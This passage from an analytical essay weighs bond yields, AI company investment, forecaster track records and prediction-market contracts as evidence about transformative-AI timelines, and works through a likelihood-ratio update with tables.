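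Those beliefs deserve some weight because the companies see customers' orders and unreleased models before the public does, but the companies can all make the same mistake. Wachter and Wachter give the example of fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers then needed. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, compared with 2.4% forecast for AI in 2026. Competing companies may also each build for a market that only one of them can win. Wachter and Wachter tested this by assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity still ranged from 2 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so competition alone doesn't explain the spending.

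The five figures are also not independent of one another. Part of the estimate for Amazon in 2027 rests on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips, so the same optimism about AI can influence both the customers' plans and the supplier's. Share prices also affect investment. In Caballero's model, high valuations cause companies to build more, and the new capacity can remain after share prices fall. Heavy spending is then partly a result of investors' optimism, so it can't confirm that the optimism is justified.

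Investment also reflects expectations for only the next few years. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, those installed in 2026 have to earn most of their cost by about 2030. A company that expected transformative AI in 2045 would have no reason to buy chips for it now.

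## Weighing asset prices against AI forecasters

A reader who wants an AI timeline can consult bond yields or people who study AI. To compare the two, the reader needs to know how wrong each is likely to be, in the same unit. For bonds, this means converting an error in the yield into an error in the probability of transformative AI.

### What a wrong normal yield costs

The earlier bond example assumed a normal yield of 2%, meaning the 30-year real yield investors would want if none of them expected transformative AI. An analyst who sets the normal yield half a percentage point too low will attribute half a point of yield to AI when it has some other cause. The example's conversion formula then gives a 14% chance of transformative AI, even if investors see no chance of it. An error of a full point gives 26%.

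Errors in the other direction produce impossible probabilities. The 30-year real yield fell to −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 year real interest rate*. With a normal yield of 2%, the formula gives a −108% chance of transformative AI. The normal yield must have been much lower than 2% that month, and it may be higher than 2% now.

Economists disagree by more than half a percentage point about what belongs in a normal yield. The table converts the disagreements and distortions from earlier sections, assuming each affected a 30-year yield for the bond's whole life.

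| Disagreement or distortion | Size | Chance of transformative AI it could imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between four models of the natural rate on the same day | about 1 point | 26% |
| Liquidity premium when TIPS were new | up to 1 point | 26% |
| Published estimates of the natural rate in 2019 | 0.5% to 2% | 36% |
| Normal yield, from Rachel's natural rate to Chow and colleagues' model | 0.6% to 2.8% | 48% |
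| Liquidity premium at its 2008 peak | about 3 points | 59% |

The disagreements about the natural rate are also disagreements about premia, because a real yield is the natural rate plus whatever premia investors charge.

Policy announcements can also noticeably move bond yields. In August 2026 the US Treasury said it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, which briefly lowered 30-year yields by about 9 basis points, according to Tipswatch. Someone inferring AI timelines from yields alone would have read that drop as a fall of almost three percentage points in the probability of transformative AI.

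Larger swings happen within a year. The ordinary 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.63% on 27 February 2026 to 5.66% on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The 30-year breakeven had stayed between 2.2% and 2.3% up to August, so most of the rise was probably in real yields. If the whole rise was in real yields and reflected AI, investors raised their estimate by 27 points in seven months. But the Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) attributed the rise to inflation and heavy corporate borrowing. A strategist quoted by 刘 (2026), in *美国30年期国债收益率盘中触及24年来高点*, said that inflation and the government's deficit were making investors want a higher term premium.

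### How strongly a yield favours one belief over another

An analyst can still ask which beliefs fit the observed yield best. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that yield if investors hold one belief, divided by its probability if they hold another. Suppose the normal yield is 2% on average, and that other influences push the actual yield above or below the predicted one in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Then

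likelihood ∝ e^(−(observed yield − predicted yield)² / (2 × 0.75²)).

The standard deviation of 0.75 is a judgement, but a reasonable one. Between 2010, when the Treasury resumed selling 30-year TIPS, and June 2026, their yield ranged from −0.44% to 2.73%. That range is a little over four standard deviations wide, about what a bell curve would produce.

The table scores four beliefs using the predicted yields from the bond example, where 1 means a perfect match between predicted and observed yields. The 2.7% yield is close to the April 2026 average of 2.66% in the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*.

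| Chance investors see of transformative AI | Predicted yield | Score if the yield is 2.7% | Score if the yield is 3.0% | Score at 3.0% if AI may not affect yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 2.35% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 2.74% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 4.30% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

A yield of 2.7% is about 6 times as likely if investors see no chance of transformative AI as if they see a 50% chance. That is useful evidence against investors being very confident in transformative AI. But the same yield is 1.5 times as likely if they see a 20% chance as if they see none, which is almost no evidence either way.

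The 6 to 1 ratio depends heavily on the assumed noise. It would be 63 to 1 with a standard deviation of half a point and less than 3 to 1 with a standard deviation of a full point. Collecting more data barely helps, because a premium that distorts the yield in March will usually still be there in April. The 250 daily yields from one year therefore amount to little more than one observation.

The 30-year real yield has since risen to about 3%. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) gives 2.95% for 24 September. On 23 November the ordinary 30-year yield was 5.295%, which leaves about 3.0% after subtracting a breakeven of 2.26%. At that level, the evidence favors "no chance" over "50%" by less than 2 to 1. A rise of 0.3 points, which government borrowing could easily cause, removed most of the evidence against investors being confident.

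Changing the normal yield has an even greater effect. At today's 3%, with the same noise, the results are:

| Assumed normal yield | Which belief the yield favours |
|---|---|
| 1.14%, the average since 2010 | "50%" over "no chance", by 18 to 1 |
| 2%, as in the bond example | "No chance" over "50%", by about 2 to 1 |
| 2.8%, from Chow and colleagues' model | "No chance" over "50%", by 49 to 1 |

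Readers who disagree about the normal yield can therefore see the same bond price and come away nearly certain of opposite conclusions.

These calculations assume that expecting AI raises yields, although yields fell around the releases of closed models. The last column of the first table treats it as equally likely that the Ramsey rule works as stated or that expectations of AI have no net effect on yields, so each belief's score is averaged with the "no chance" score. The best-fitting belief then scores only about twice as high as the worst. At 2.7%, the 6 to 1 odds against a 50% chance would fall to less than 2 to 1. If expectations of AI lowered yields, a low yield could count in favour of short timelines.

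### The record of people who forecast AI

Even a perfect measure of investors' beliefs would be useful only if investors knew something about AI. The alternative is to ask people who study AI, and some of their forecasts can already be checked.

The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people who forecast, around the start of 2025, where AI would be at the end of that year. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts.

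| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
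| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasters had an RMSE of about 12 points, compared with 35 for a no-change forecast. The ratio of the two, 0.35, is better than nearly all the results for oil and inflation. But a no-change forecast is easy to beat when scores rise every year, and four questions are a small sample.

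The respondents did worse on AI's effects in the world. Their revenue forecast was about half the outcome, partly because the $4.7 billion baseline was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents also put only a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

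The most important finding for timelines is that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. A person can forecast benchmarks accurately and still be wrong about what high scores mean for the economy, so good benchmark forecasts can't settle the dispute between short and long timelines.

Earlier forecasters were much too cautious. In a 2021 contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, they predicted that the best AI system would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. The best system scored 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other subjects, were at first 95% sure that AI would score no higher than 55% on MATH in 2024. A system reached 69.6% by June 2023. AI specialists in the same tournament did better, and users of Metaculus did better still.

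People who make predictions in public usually err the other way. jessicata, who grades such predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. One forecaster predicted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, would be 75% by the end of the year, but it was about 37%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, during 2025. jessicata notes a selection effect, since people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to say so publicly.

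The largest panel of established experts has underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, and only 23% of the panel expected at least 90%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

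The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance were the same each year, that would be about 6% a year. AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, within a year and a half of the forecast. One surprise doesn't refute such a forecast, but a quarter of the experts had put the chance for the whole period below 30%.

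The panel's economic forecasts mostly concern 2030 or later, so they are still hard to score. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". AI's abilities have exceeded most experts' forecasts, but its measurable effect on growth has not.

Murphy and colleagues also found that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. A reader who adopts one expert's range of outcomes is therefore using too narrow a range. If variation means variance, the panel's combined range is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's.

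### How arrival dates have moved

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) will arrive, but large revisions show how much forecasters had been missing. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI moved from around the middle of the century in early 2022 to the early 2030s by spring 2023. These dates are about 20 years apart, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

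The 30-year real yield rose by about two points in 2022, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so the rise doesn't show that bond investors were reacting to the same news as AI forecasters.

The most recent forecasts are for even earlier dates. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects forecasts from Metaculus and from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. On 26 June 2026 it listed a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030, 72% before 2035 and 83% before 2045.

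Another forecast on the same list, closer to what a bond could reflect, gives a 25% chance that US output per person will grow by 15% in a single year by the first half of the 2030s. That is half the growth rate Chow and colleagues require, and it would have to last only one year. Forecasters who think AGI will probably arrive before 2035 therefore mostly don't expect explosive growth by then. Comparing their AGI dates directly with bond yields makes forecasters and markets look further apart than they are.

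### Event contracts

An event contract pays a fixed amount if a stated event happens by a stated date. The event can be an AI development, so the contract's price doesn't depend on a normal yield or on how AI affects interest rates. Real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket list these contracts. Many of the AI contracts settle within weeks or months, such as those on which company's model will lead the Arena leaderboard at the end of the month. They test whether traders can predict the next few releases, which helps little in judging whether an AI milestone will arrive in the 2030s.

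Contracts on AGI itself need a rule for deciding whether it has arrived, and the easiest one is a company's announcement. Polymarket traders, for example, could bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI during 2025, which it did not. Such a contract is partly a bet on the company's publicity, since OpenAI might announce AGI early to impress investors or never use the word.

Long-dated forecasts have a different weakness. AI Digest listed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but a 78% chance before 2040, which is impossible because the second period contains the first. If these were real contracts, a trader could buy "yes" on 2040 for 78 cents and "no" on 2039 for 20 cents. The pair would cost 98 cents and pay at least $1 whatever happens. But the guaranteed profit is only about 2% over 13 years, so traders would have little reason to tie up their money, and the mistake would persist even on a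 real-money exchange.

The spacing of the dates is also odd. The forecasts imply that if AGI has not arrived by the start of 2028, its chance of arriving is about 19% a year in 2028 and 2029, 4% in 2030, and about 10% a year from 2031 to 2034. There is no known reason why AGI would be unusually unlikely to arrive in 2030. The dip probably appears because different people answered each question at different times, and the probabilities are only accurate to within several points.

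### Whom to defer to

One argument for relying on asset prices is that investors lose money when they are wrong about AI, while Metaculus users lose points. Another is that people who answer surveys about AI are unusual. Three-quarters of respondents to the 2025 survey saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Murphy and colleagues' experts put the chance that AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution at 32%, compared with 22% among members of the public. Government bond investors hold all kinds of views on AI, and many have no interest in it.

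Specialists also have a poor record in markets where a price was available. From 1991 to 2007, firms that forecast oil prices did much worse than a futures price they could have copied. Economists define transformative AI as an economic event, and people can know how language models work without knowing how fast hospitals or building firms will use them. The AI forecasters' errors on revenue and public opinion are consistent with this.

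Specialists have the advantage of forecasting AI directly, with dates and definitions, and several of their forecasts have been good. Inferring anything about AI from a yield requires an estimate of the normal rate, a risk adjustment and a disputed theory. Prices may also fail to reflect specialists' beliefs, as they failed to reflect some well-informed amateurs' worries about the coronavirus in early February 2020.

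AI specialists have a record of forecasting what AI systems will be able to do over the next few years, and there is no such record for bond prices. I would therefore follow the specialists on that question, but raise their estimates by a few percentage points because they have been too cautious about mathematics in the past. Neither specialists nor investors have a record of forecasting whether those abilities will lead to explosive growth, and I would give more weight to investors' general knowledge of the economy on that question.

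### A worked update

A reader can combine the sources by starting with the specialists' forecast and then adjusting it for the yield. The event being forecast is AI that pushes growth to 30% a year, or causes extinction, by the mid-2030s. The weights are illustrative.

| Specialists' forecast | Figure used | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of 15% growth in one year | 25% | 50% |
| 74% chance of AGI before 2036, halved in case growth doesn't follow quickly | 37% | 25% |
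| 32% chance that AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution | 32% | 25% |

The weighted average is about 30%. The growth forecast gets the most weight because it is closest to what a bond would reflect. The halving is the weakest assumption, and if AGI led quickly to explosive growth only one time in five, the average would be 24%.

The second step requires an estimate of how well investors' beliefs track the truth. The next table gives two readers' assumptions about how likely investors are to hold each belief if transformative AI is coming by the mid-2030s and if it is not.

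| Chance investors see | Doubter: AI is coming | Doubter: AI is not coming | Believer: AI is coming | Believer: AI is not coming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 45% | 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 17% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | 8% | 50% | 5% |

The doubter thinks investors know only a little about AI and gives the Ramsey rule even odds of working. The believer thinks investors are well informed and trusts the rule completely. Both use a normal yield of 2% and noise of 0.75 percentage points.

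For the doubter, multiplying each belief's probability by its score at a 3% yield and adding up gives 0.505 if AI is coming and 0.490 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.03. Odds of 30 to 70 become about 31 to 70, so the doubter's 30% becomes 31%. Repeating the sum for other yields gives:

| 30-year real yield | Doubter's 30% becomes | Believer's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6%, as at the end of 2022 | 28% | 13% |
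| 3.0%, as now | 31% | 29% |
| 5.0% | 44% | 80% |

At the end of 2022, the two readers would have disagreed sharply about what the bond market implied. Today they hardly disagree, because a 3% yield is too high to suggest that investors dismiss AI and too low to suggest that they are confident in it. Even at 5%, the doubter would put the probability of transformative AI below 50%. If the Ramsey rule held and the normal yield were still 2%, a yield that high would almost prove that investors expected transformative AI, but the doubter thinks investors are nearly as likely to expect it when it isn't coming as when it is.

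The calculation overstates how much each source adds to the other because it treats them as independent. Investors read AI forecasts, and forecasters watch company spending on data centres. A reader who thinks the specialists' 30% already reflects much of the yield's information should change their estimate less than the table implies.
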